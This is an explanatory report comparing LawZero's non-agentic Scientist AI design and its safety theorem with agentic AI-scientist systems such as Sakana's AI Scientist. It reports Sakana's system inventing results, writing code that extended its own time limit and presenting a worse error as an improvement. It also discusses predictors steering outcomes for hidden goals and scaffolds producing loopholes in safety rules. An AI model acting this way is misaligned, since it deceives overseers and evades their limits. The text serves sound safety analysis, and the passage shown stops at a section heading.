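# Non-agentic Scientist AI and the agentic AI-scientist systems of 2024–2025: what each can do, and how much autonomy contributes

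## What is being compared, and how to judge a claim about autonomy

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a safer way to get scientific help from AI, and LawZero, a nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded the same year, is building it. Most other work on automating research in 2024 and 2025 used agentic systems. Companies and laboratories put language models inside programs that plan, search the literature, write code and sometimes direct laboratory work, and reported papers and drug candidates as results.

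Bengio and colleagues hold that a machine can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) instead defines an AI scientist as an agent that observes the world through experiments and forms models to explain what it observes. King's group built Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s. *The Scientist AI*, an overview of LawZero's project by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that LawZero's system would run no experiments itself, so it would not be a scientist by King's definition. This disagreement is partly about the word "scientist". The rest is an empirical question about how much of an agentic system's findings come from its freedom to choose its own steps, and how much from the model, the computing, the tools and the people who picked out the good results.

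The systems under comparison are:

- LawZero's Scientist AI, proposed in February 2025 and still under construction in 2026.
- The AI Scientist from Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, which writes machine-learning papers (August 2024; second version April 2025). It has no connection with LawZero's system.
- Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes mainly biomedical hypotheses (announced February 2025, in *Nature*, in May 2026).
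- Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse (2025, in *Nature*, in May 2026), and other systems that plan or interpret laboratory experiments.
- For contrast, predictors and fixed search programs such as AlphaFold 2 (2021), which predicts protein structures, and FunSearch (2023), which searches for mathematical constructions by writing programs.

### From language model to agent

A language model takes in text and returns probabilities for the next word. Drawing words one after another from these probabilities produces an answer. On its own, the model cannot look anything up or run code. An agentic system adds a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that determines when to call the model and what to do with its output. The scaffold sends the model a goal, a list of tools (such as a literature search or a Python interpreter) and a record of everything so far. The model returns text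 that names a tool and an input for it. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the budget runs out or the model's output signals that the task is complete.

Engineers also use the word "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The difference doesn't affect how to judge a discovery. More importantly, Anthropic points out that anyone who tests "an agent" tests the scaffold and the model together. A good score alone therefore cannot show which of them produced the result. Separating their contributions requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that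 part contributes. For instance, an ablation might test the same scaffold with a weaker model, or the same model with no scaffold.

Scaffolds also use a lot of test-time compute, meaning computing used while a trained model works on a problem rather than during its training. This alone can look like agency. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, or about 88% for 20 attempts. If the system also has a checker, which is any procedure that tests a candidate answer (a program, a proof checker, a simulation, a laboratory assay), it can discard the failures and return a success. This raises its score from 10% to 88% without the system choosing any next steps. Without a checker, a random pick from the 20 answers is still right only 10% of the time.

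### The three pillars of agency

Agency means choosing actions over several steps to bring about a goal. Bengio and colleagues divide it into three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a weighing scale, which can only display a weight, with an internet-connected language model, which can send emails, query databases and execute code. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A goal-directed system favours one outcome in the world over another, all else being equal, as a chess engine favours winning.

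Bengio and colleagues illustrate the boundary with a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. Ordinary training scores the classifier by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, so if the evidence gives a 50% chance that a compound is toxic, the best-scoring answer is 50%. If every toxic example is counted twice, the best-scoring answer for a true probability p becomes 2p/(1 + p), which is 67% in this case. The increase reflects a preference of whoever set the weights rather than any new observation. LawZero wants prediction without such a preference. Its design keeps the intelligence, aims to remove goal-directedness, and limits the affordances to little more than returning probabilities.

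A scaffold affects the same pillars of agency that LawZero wants to limit. Bengio and colleagues point out that a language model trained only to match human text has no goal in this sense. Yet it behaves as if it had one when a scaffold writes a goal into the input at every step, because the model then continues the text as a person with that goal would. They say the same could happen to the Scientist AI if a user kept asking it what an agent would do next, carried out the answers and fed back the results. Agency therefore belongs to the whole assembly, and inspecting the model alone can't show how agentic the assembly is. The pillars also don't give a ranking, since a system with many tools and a short-lived goal is not obviously more or less agentic than one with few tools and a lasting goal.

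### Autonomy is a separate matter

Autonomy is the share of the decisions in a research project that the system makes without a person. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish it from agency. In their example, an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has low agency but high autonomy. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. They treat autonomy as a design decision and describe five roles that a developer can give the user of the same agent, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

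King makes a similar distinction for science, with a scale from level 0 (the AI only does the calculations people ask for) to level 5 (it finds important problems and pursues them with no human part in the discovery). The scale doesn't measure quality. King notes that a level 3 system, which runs experiments within a question that people have set, may make an important discovery, while a level 5 system may produce trivial or wrong work. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses the words differently, making autonomy one of four components of agency, along with efficacy, goal complexity and generality. That definition may suit regulators, but it makes it awkward to ask what autonomy adds.

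A system's overall label is poor evidence of how autonomous it is. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) lists both versions of Sakana's AI Scientist among the "fully autonomous systems". Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed the full papers on 24 research systems for *Autonomous Research Agents* and recorded that people gave Sakana's first version its topic and a code template. Both descriptions can be true if they refer to different parts of the work. People were involved at one or more points in 21 of the 24 systems. A second coder regraded ten of the systems using only the abstracts, and agreed with the first coder on the autonomy level of five.

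The term "multi-agent" is no better as a guide. Nature Asia's press release *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) describes Co-Scientist and Robin as systems of "multiple autonomous, specialized AI agents", and also reports both teams as saying that a scientist would always be in the loop. These statements are compatible because the term describes how the software is put together. A program that calls a model ten times for ideas, ten times for criticism and once for a ranking could be advertised as a team of 21 agents. Yet a programmer fixed the order of those steps in advance, and a biologist sets the question, picks an idea from the program's top five and runs the experiment. A single model in an open-ended loop, with a free choice of tools and a week to run, would have far more agency and also more autonomy.

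### The seven decisions

It is better to drop the single grade and ask about each decision in the research loop, the cycle that a project goes through, often many times:

1. Question: what to work on, and what would count as an answer.
2. Hypothesis: which explanations or solutions to put forward.
3. Selection: which of them deserve a test.
4. Experiment design: what to measure, and with what controls.
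5. Execution: how to carry out the experiment, including what to do when a step fails.
6. Analysis: what the data show.
7. Stopping: whether to go on, change course or stop and report.

Surveys more often list the stages of research, and *A Survey of AI Scientists* lists six. But a system can do all the work of a stage while a person makes the most important decision. For this reason, Ding and colleagues distinguish running experiments from judging what is new, valid and sufficiently supported. They observe that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment.

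The seven also do not carry equal weight, so a score such as "five out of seven" would make little sense. Human selection, in which people choose which outputs to test, submit or report, is probably the easiest to leave out of a write-up. A researcher who reads sixty machine-made hypotheses and sends the best three to the laboratory may spend only an afternoon on it, but may have supplied most of the value. Eight of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with no account of how the results were selected.

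### Five questions for a claimed discovery

The first step in judging a claim about autonomy is to state what was found, as narrowly as the evidence allows. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) proposes labeling every claim as speculative, supported by observation, not refuted by a limited intervention, or independently replicated. A hypothesis that specialists find exciting is still only speculative. The second step is to identify who made each of the seven decisions.

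The third question is whether the finding was new, which is hard to judge. Most automated systems search a database of papers and have a language model judge whether any is too similar. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports that even experts often disagree about the novelty of a whole proposal, and that it is better to check claim by claim. On 100 proposals that mixed new material with one contribution from earlier work, a claim-level check rightly kept 91, against 76 for the strongest existing check. Novelty alone is also worth little, because an idea may be missing from the literature because it is wrong. Ding and colleagues recount a blind study in which reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. When researchers carried out ideas of both kinds in a follow-up, the ones rated highly for novelty did not hold up.

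Fourth, how was the result confirmed? The worry is that one system proposes the hypothesis, chooses the experiment, interprets the result and judges its own conclusion. It also matters whether an outside check guides the search or comes after it. Ding and colleagues found nine systems whose results fed back into the next step, but an outside physical measurement drove the loop in only one of them, a 2020 materials platform that predates language-model agents. ChatBattery, a newer system, had a final candidate confirmed by laboratory synthesis, but only after the search. Such a test is good evidence for the candidate but much weaker evidence that the system can learn from experiments.

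The last question is what the result was compared with, and press releases leave this out most often. Useful comparisons include the same model asked once, the same model with equal test-time compute but no freedom to plan, a simple search program, random choice, and experts given the same time.

### The questions at work

Here is an invented case. A university announces that an AI system has discovered a treatment for a fungus that attacks wheat. The paper behind the announcement gives these details:

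| Decision | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Find a cheap existing compound that stops the fungus | Researchers |
| Hypothesis | 60 compounds, each with a proposed mechanism | System |
| Selection | Two biologists pick 5 from the system's top 20 | Both |
| Experiment design | The system drafts a protocol; a biologist changes the doses and adds a control | Both |
| Execution | A technician grows the fungus in dishes | People |
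| Analysis | The system fits growth curves; 3 of the 5 compounds slow growth | System |
| Stopping | The team stops after one round and reports the best compound | Researchers |

The team found a compound that slows the growth of a fungus in a dish. They didn't test it on plants, so it is not yet known to be a treatment. A search turns up a 2009 paper on the same compound and a related fungus in barley, so the new part is the species and perhaps the mechanism. The dish experiment was a check independent of the model, but it tested only growth, not the mechanism, which was the system's most original contribution.

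The experiment had no comparison group. If 40% of the compounds in the supplier's antifungal catalogue would slow this fungus anyway, five compounds drawn at random would give three or more successes about 32% of the time, so three out of five is weak evidence that the system did better than chance. A better experiment would test several dozen compounds from each of four sources: the full system, one call to the same model, the biologists without any AI, and a random draw. The technician would not know which source each compound came from. If the single call did as well as the full system, the credit would go to the model and not to the scaffold. If the full system did better only when the biologists chose from its list, they would deserve much of the credit.

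## How the non-agentic Scientist AI would do research, and what exists of it

Suppose the biologists in the wheat-fungus example want to know how their best compound works. It may block an enzyme that the fungus needs to build its cell wall, or it may just make the dish too acidic for the fungus to grow, in which case it probably won't help a farmer. An agentic system would plan and carry out steps until it had an answer. LawZero's Scientist AI would give a probability for each theory and propose experiments to tell them apart. The biologists would run the experiments and decide what to do with the results.

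### Theories first, answers second

The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues has two parts. A world model generates causal theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

The world model should generate each theory in proportion to its Bayesian posterior, which is the theory's probability given the data. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The prior favours simple theories by halving with each extra bit needed to write the theory down. Suppose the acidity theory takes three bits fewer than the enzyme theory. Its prior is then 2³ = 8 times as high. If the data are 16 times as likely under the enzyme theory, the enzyme theory's posterior is twice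 as high as the acidity theory's. A theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which language to use.

To answer a question, the inference machine should average the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by its posterior probability. Suppose the compound has a 60% chance of protecting living plants if the enzyme theory is true, and a 3% chance if the acidity theory is true. With odds of 2 to 1 in favor of the enzyme theory, the answer is ⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 3% = 41%. Ordinary training often produces a network that relies on one explanation, which here would give an overconfident 60%.

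There are far too many possible theories to average over one by one, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. Much of its training data could come from simulations based on the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo became better than any human by training on games generated from the rules. Scientific laws are also short, so a fairly small number of well-chosen experiments might be enough to identify them, and simulated data could teach the network their consequences.

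The comparison with AlphaGo is limited because its programmers already knew the rules of the game. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this approach has generally worked less well when a system must learn the rules from data. When the proposal came out, researchers had used the proposed sampling methods to produce causal models, but only in narrow domains, with theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate. Nobody had shown that the methods would work at the scale of the leading AI models.

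The inference machine also keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same answer. This is a safety measure, because in Bengio and colleagues' account an agent needs some lasting internal state to keep track of its goal. Since the machine has no memory, the biologists have to keep their record of experiments and results outside the system, either in the data set or in the text of the next query.

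### The research cycle

The world model samples theories that could explain the existing data. An experiment generator then proposes experiments that would help to decide between them. People carry out or simulate an experiment. The results are added to the data, which changes the probabilities of the theories, and the cycle repeats.

The experiment generator needs a way to score experiments, and Bengio and colleagues use information gain. This is the expected fall in uncertainty over the competing theories from running an experiment, measured in bits. The standard formula is

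I(T;O) = H(O) − H(O|T)

where T is the true theory and O is the outcome of the experiment. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome that happens with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 50% and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome before the experiment. H(O|T) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if someone revealed which theory was true.

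Now take the simple case in which the enzyme theory and the acidity theory each start at 50%. The biologists could do one of three things:

- A: grow the fungus in a dish with a buffer, a chemical that keeps the acidity constant.
- B: try the compound on a related fungus.
- C: measure growth after only an hour, when the readings are mostly noise.

| | A: buffered dish | B: related fungus | C: one-hour reading |
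|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slower growth if the enzyme theory is true | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chance of slower growth if the acidity theory is true | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty about the outcome (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty if the true theory were known (bits) | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Probability of the enzyme theory if growth slows | 90% | 60% | 50% |

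All three outcomes are equally hard to predict, so the experiments would tie on H(O) alone. The second term separates them because all of the uncertainty in C is noise, while about half of the uncertainty in A comes from not knowing which theory is true.

If the biologists run A and growth slows, the enzyme theory's posterior probability is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. If growth doesn't slow, it is 0.1. Either result reduces their uncertainty about the theories from 1 bit to 0.47, which is the gain of 0.53 bits. If growth slowed the first time, running A again would gain only an expected 0.21 bits, because the enzyme theory is already much more likely. Its probability would rise to 98.8% if growth slowed again and fall to 50% if it didn't.

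Two theories and three experiments are easy to work through by hand. With huge numbers of both, this is impossible, so Bengio and colleagues would train a second network to estimate the information gain. Each training example takes three steps:

1. The current version of the experiment generator proposes an experiment, such as A.
2. The world model samples a theory, such as the enzyme theory.
3. The system samples an outcome on the assumption that the theory is true, such as slower growth.

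The network's training target is the logarithm of the sampled outcome's probability under the sampled theory divided by its overall probability. In this case slower growth has a probability of 0.9 under the theory and 0.5 overall, so the target is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. One time in ten, the sampled outcome would be normal growth, with a target of log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, the same information gain as before. The network can therefore learn the right value from many single draws, without a laboratory.

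Bengio and colleagues would then use the estimates to train the experiment generator with GFlowNets, a method that teaches a network to produce many different high-scoring candidates instead of only the best one. The generator would propose more informative experiments more often. If the probability of proposing an experiment were strictly proportional to its information gain, the generator would choose A about 95% of the time and B about 5%. The Scientist AI would also be used to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments.

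The score depends on which theories the world model generated. If the compound works by binding a nutrient in the dish, and the world model never generated this theory, experiment A could raise the probability of the enzyme theory to 90% even though it is false. The formula also leaves out the time and money an experiment takes. An experiment that yields 0.53 bits but takes a year may be a worse choice than one that yields 0.03 bits in an afternoon. And people don't always want information about theories. A farmer would be happy with a treatment that works even if nobody understands it. Any research method has these problems, but here people would have to notice them and change the question or the score.

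Of the seven decisions, people would set the question and carry out the experiments. They would also decide when to stop, because the cycle has no stopping rule. The system would propose hypotheses, weigh them, suggest experiments and update on the results. In principle, then, a non-agentic system could do much of the intellectual work. Bengio and colleagues add that narrow versions might be enough for now, since most research stays within one field, and they cite AlphaFold as the best-known precedent.

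### The 2026 revision

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, revised the design and made a formal case for its safety. The design now centres on the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. This differs from the probability a language model assigns to the next word, since a popular falsehood can be very likely to appear in text.

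**Contextualization** is meant to keep these two things apart by rewriting the training data before they reach the Predictor. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a communication act, a record of what a source said and when. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society wrote in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true whether or not the claim is, and the Predictor must assign a probability to the claim itself. LawZero hopes that the Predictor will learn to explain what people write, including their goals and lies, without learning to imitate it.

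This matters for science because most scientific knowledge reaches a computer as text. Bengio and colleagues would treat a published theory as a communication act, so the Predictor could doubt the consensus. But it is hard to say which statements count as facts. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement, although researchers inferred it from many studies rather than measuring it directly. Under the 2026 paper's proposal, designers can treat some scientific statements as facts. The Predictor takes these as given, so a mistaken one could rule out the correct theory from the start.

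**The Explainer** is the part of the new design closest to the earlier theory generator. Given a question, it proposes unobserved statements that might help to answer it, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. Suppose the question is whether the compound will protect living wheat, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the compound blocks the enzyme". The Predictor might give this statement a probability of 70%, and give the compound an 80% chance of working if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The answer is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. The system can average over several such sets of statements and show them to the user as its explanation. Whenever the data contain someone's claim, the Explainer must also propose the statement that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to judge truth in fields where the data consist almost entirely of what people have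 said.

**Consequence invariance** is the rule that no part of training may reward or select a Predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the result of a match. The player could guarantee a correct prediction by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose.

Bengio and colleagues give a more precise example, in which a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the Predictor's latest published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%, so any forecast in this range is correct. Training for accuracy alone would therefore not prevent a Predictor from steering the marker to +5 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 25% whenever it is to the right.

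Their formal definition uses symmetry. If swapping left and right leaves the prior and everything in the past unchanged, it must leave the Predictor unchanged too. So the Predictor must give a step right at position 3 the same probability as a step left at position −3. Heading for +5 from everywhere breaks this rule. The rule doesn't protect against heading for 0, as they acknowledge, because 0 is its own mirror image. They require the symmetry only of the training process, since a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors.

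Under this rule, the system can still learn from experiments. The results may be added to a larger data set for a later training run or to the context of a new query, but they can't serve as a reward for the Predictor that suggested the experiment.

**The guardrail** checks each answer before the system releases it. The designers name a harmful event, and the Predictor estimates its probability with and without the answer's release. If release would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm) by more than a set threshold, the system returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no answer. If the risk without an answer were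 1%, release would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. A toxicologist with a legitimate reason to ask might also get no answer, depending on the context and the threshold.

The experiment generator does not appear in the 2026 paper. Bengio and colleagues still mention hypothesis generation and scientific work as uses of the Predictor, but they have not updated their 2025 sketch of how it would choose experiments.

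### What the safety theorem covers

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than the designers allow, compared with a system that never answers. The bound is

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues define the two quantities by sorting all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the correct posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any band is dangerous and training multiplies this share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion,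 the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The proof is a few lines of algebra, and its usefulness depends mainly on whether both quantities are small. The argument that R_shell is small is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

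That number depends heavily on the errors being independent, which the authors assume only for illustration. Errors in neural networks often have a common cause, and a single false belief about what distresses people could produce most of the 10,000 errors at once. The theorem doesn't require independence, but without it there is much less reason to expect such a tiny share. The authors accept that their more detailed argument could fail if the dangerous errors barely affect the training loss.

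For C_bad, the paper relies on consequence invariance. If training never rewards consequences, it could favour the dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a plausible assumption. Neither quantity can be calculated in practice. Testers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove it. The paper also gives a weaker result that does not depend on the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the correct posterior, and it is then safe if the guardrail would be adequate with that posterior.

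The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It does not cover deliberate misuse, unintentional errors from too little data or computing, or agentic systems built on top of the Predictor. Safety also depends on the data, because even a perfectly honest Predictor will miss a hazard that nothing in the data indicates.

The theorem also concerns safety, and does not show that the Predictor would be good at science. The paper argues separately that the Predictor becomes accurate with enough data and computing power, but does not estimate how much is enough. Part of this argument assumes that facts about the world usually explain what people write better than other people's statements do. That assumption is more plausible for the boiling point of water than for a field in which most papers repeat one another.

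Some of the most important parts are still missing. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They expect that a training objective can meet the formal definition of consequence invariance, and they sketch one possible construction, but they have not shown that this construction meets the definition. Since the Predictor would not start from an existing language model, someone would have to contextualize a vast amount of text and then train a new network on it. Until LawZero does this, nobody can know whether contextualization separates facts from claims accurately enough, or how much it reduces performance.

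### The scaffold objection

A scaffold can easily turn a predictor into an agent. This is a particular problem for research, because a useful research system has to search the literature, run code and respond to what it finds. It seems LawZero must either leave out a planning loop and fall behind its competitors, or include one and end up with an agent.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the loop can be agentic without making the Predictor agentic. The goals and the rules for choosing actions would be written in ordinary code that people can read and audit, or left to people. The Predictor would only supply probabilities. It could use tools, but only to answer the current query more accurately, and training must not reward it for the effects of its tool calls. If a learned component chooses the tools, its only objective should also be better predictions.

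This is a good defence of the Predictor, but it means abandoning the claim that the whole system is non-agentic. The authors acknowledge that a system combining the Predictor with a scaffold may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. Their theorem does not cover such a system.

LawZero's version would still differ from most current agents. Developers often train the model inside an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks, and the same model may then choose the steps and judge the results. That model could have learned goals that appear nowhere in the code. In LawZero's version, the goal would be written down, and the component that estimates the risks would not have been trained to achieve goals.

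But an auditor who understands the code may still be unable to predict what it will do. A ten-line program could ask the Predictor which action is most likely to lead to a cure, carry out that action and repeat. Its later actions would depend on answers the Predictor hasn't given yet. Bengio and colleagues warned about a version of this problem in 2025. They wrote that asking the system for plans could bring back the dangers of goal-seeking, including harmful intermediate goals and loopholes in the safety rules, even though it wasn't trained with rewards.

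A system that scores experiments by information gain might give a high score to tampering with the source of its data. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such tampering from the experiments the system may consider, and have it reason as if its own computations were outside the world of the experiment. This may well work for experiments on a dish of fungus, but it is harder to see how to list every form of tampering in advance for a system with access to the internet.

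The research cycle is therefore close to the boundary between non-agentic and agentic systems. The software only answers questions as long as biologists choose from the proposals and run the experiments. If a program picked the top proposal and sent it to a laboratory robot, the whole system would be agentic, with the goal of reducing uncertainty, even though the Predictor could be identical. The automated system would differ from other AI scientists mainly in how LawZero had trained the model and where it had specified the goal.

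LawZero is itself working on agentic extensions, which its July 2026 notice, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, described as "precisely the directions of current research". LawZero also said that separate, auditable code would handle searches and tool use, and that the guardrail would withhold answers it rated too risky.

### What exists as of December 2026

There is no known prototype of the full Scientist AI or scientific result from it. LawZero's research page listed three papers in late November 2026. Two are the 2025 proposal and the non-technical overview by Fornasiere and colleagues. The third reports experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. This may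 matter for safety, because a model might use similar signals to work out that it is in training. But the experiments do not test the Scientist AI, and the 2026 safety paper is theoretical.

Small-scale work on sampling causal models exists, as do predictors for particular fields. But nobody has publicly shown a general Predictor trained on contextualized data, or an experiment generator that uses it to choose better experiments than a scientist would. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective. This would not have the safety properties of the full design, but it would be a much cheaper way to test whether the method improves reasoning.

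LawZero will probably not pursue science first. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that the organisation had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not decided what its eventual product would be. Its immediate aim was a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. This fits the 2025 plan to adapt language models as guardrails in the short term and train a full Scientist AI later. A good guardrail would be evidence that the system can estimate harm, but little evidence that it can come up with a new theory and find the experiment that confirms it.

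In August 2025 the Gates Foundation gave LawZero a grant of undisclosed size to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. LawZero (2025) named scientific research and drug discovery among the fields that could benefit. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to developing Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that LawZero would use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada.

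## Sakana's AI Scientist: what it produced and who decided what

LawZero's design leaves every experiment to people, whereas Sakana AI set out to automate every step between choosing a topic and finishing a paper. Its AI Scientist works only on machine learning, where most experiments are programs, so it can run the experiments it proposes.

### The first version

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that starts from a template that people write. The template is working code that trains a small model on a standard task, such as a language model that learns from the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes. People also supply one or two example ideas. From there the system follows a fixed sequence:

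1. Ideas. A language model proposes research ideas and adds them to an archive, which it sees when it proposes the next one. Each idea comes with an experiment plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. Experiments. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments, one after another, revising the plan after each. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider gets the error message and tries again, up to four times.
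3. Writing. Aider fills in the paper section by section from its notes and graphs, with up to 20 rounds of searching for references.
4. Review. Another program scores the paper as a conference reviewer would.

In principle, the reviews go into the archive so that later ideas can build on earlier results. Lu and colleagues skipped this step in the runs they reported to save time, so the system did not learn from one paper to the next.

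Sakana tested the system with three templates and four language models, generating about fifty ideas for each combination. The best model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, produced 154 ideas, of which 146 passed the system's own novelty check and 83 became complete papers. Each paper cost about $10–15. The system's automated reviewer gave these papers an average score of 3.4 to 4.1, depending on the template, and a highest score of 6. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading conference, average about 6. The abstract's claim that the system can produce papers above a top conference's acceptance threshold therefore describes its best output, as scored by its own reviewer.

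The team examined one of the better papers in detail. The paper proposed splitting a diffusion model, which generates data by learning to remove noise, into one branch for overall shape and one for fine detail. On one dataset the error fell by 12.8%, and the main results table matched the experiment's logs. On another the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper presented as a "3.3% improvement". Because of a coding mistake, the detail branch also never got the extra resolution it was supposed to have. The team suspected that the method worked for a different reason than the paper gave.

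Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it works. They listed many other faults, including invented results and code that extended its own time limit, and advised readers to treat its papers as hints to follow up.

### An independent test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version on a topic they chose, reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They had assumed a prompt would be enough, but found they had to write a template first. A third-year computer science student wrote one that trained a simple recommender on a standard set of film ratings. The team used GPT-4o as the language model and supplied two example ideas, and the system added ten more.

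The system labelled all twelve ideas as novel, but both of the team's examples were already in the literature, and so was at least one of the system's own ideas, training on very small batches of data. Beel and colleagues blame the search, which matches keywords and doesn't compare papers' content in any depth. The system had marked some ideas as not novel in earlier trials, so the label was not automatic. But the check also seems weak in Sakana's own results, where Claude Sonnet 3.5 passed 95% of its own ideas and GPT-4o passed all 51 of its ideas on one template.

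Five of the twelve experiments (42%) failed because of coding errors that Aider could not fix. This is in line with Sakana's results, in which 69 of the 136 GPT-4o ideas that passed the novelty check got through their experiments. The experiments that ran were often misleading. One tested e-fold cross-validation, which saves computing by testing a model on fewer splits of the data than usual. The plan was to compare two, three, four and five splits, but the code used two every time. The system also reported that the new method performed better than the standard one, without rerunning the standard one for comparison. Beel and colleagues say better performance is impossible, because the method can only save energy.

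The test produced seven manuscripts. Four had wrong or invented numbers, and the median paper cited only five sources. Beel and colleagues compared the quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, though they also called this level of automation remarkable. The language model cost $6 a manuscript. People also spent 25 hours on the project, not counting installation, including 15 on the template. The advertised price of $15 leaves out this labor, which was probably the largest cost, although a template can serve for many papers.

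This was a small test, with one template and one dataset. It also used GPT-4o, a weaker choice than Claude Sonnet 3.5. In Sakana's own runs, GPT-4o completed 45 papers from 154 ideas, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 83 papers.

### The second version

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the template. The system starts from a broad topic and writes ideas as short research proposals, searching the literature as it goes. It then writes its code from scratch and usually downloads standard datasets from a public library.

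In the first version, each change to the code built on the one before, so a poor early choice could spoil everything after it. The second version searches a tree in which each node is one experiment, with its plan, code, results and graphs. If the code crashes, or a model that can read images detects problems in the graphs, the scaffold marks the node as buggy. It then selects several nodes to extend at the same time, including buggy ones to repair and working ones to improve. A language model judges which working nodes look most promising.

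The search has four stages: get a basic version working, tune its settings, run the main experiments, and run ablations. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from it. The system also repeats the best experiments with different random starting points to see how much the results vary. A whole paper takes several hours, up to the team's limit of 15.

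The model has more freedom here than in the first version because it can return to an earlier branch or drop a bad one. But programmers fixed the order of the stages and the rules for ending them. The last two stages end when the computing budget runs out, whether or not the evidence is strong enough.

### Three papers at a workshop

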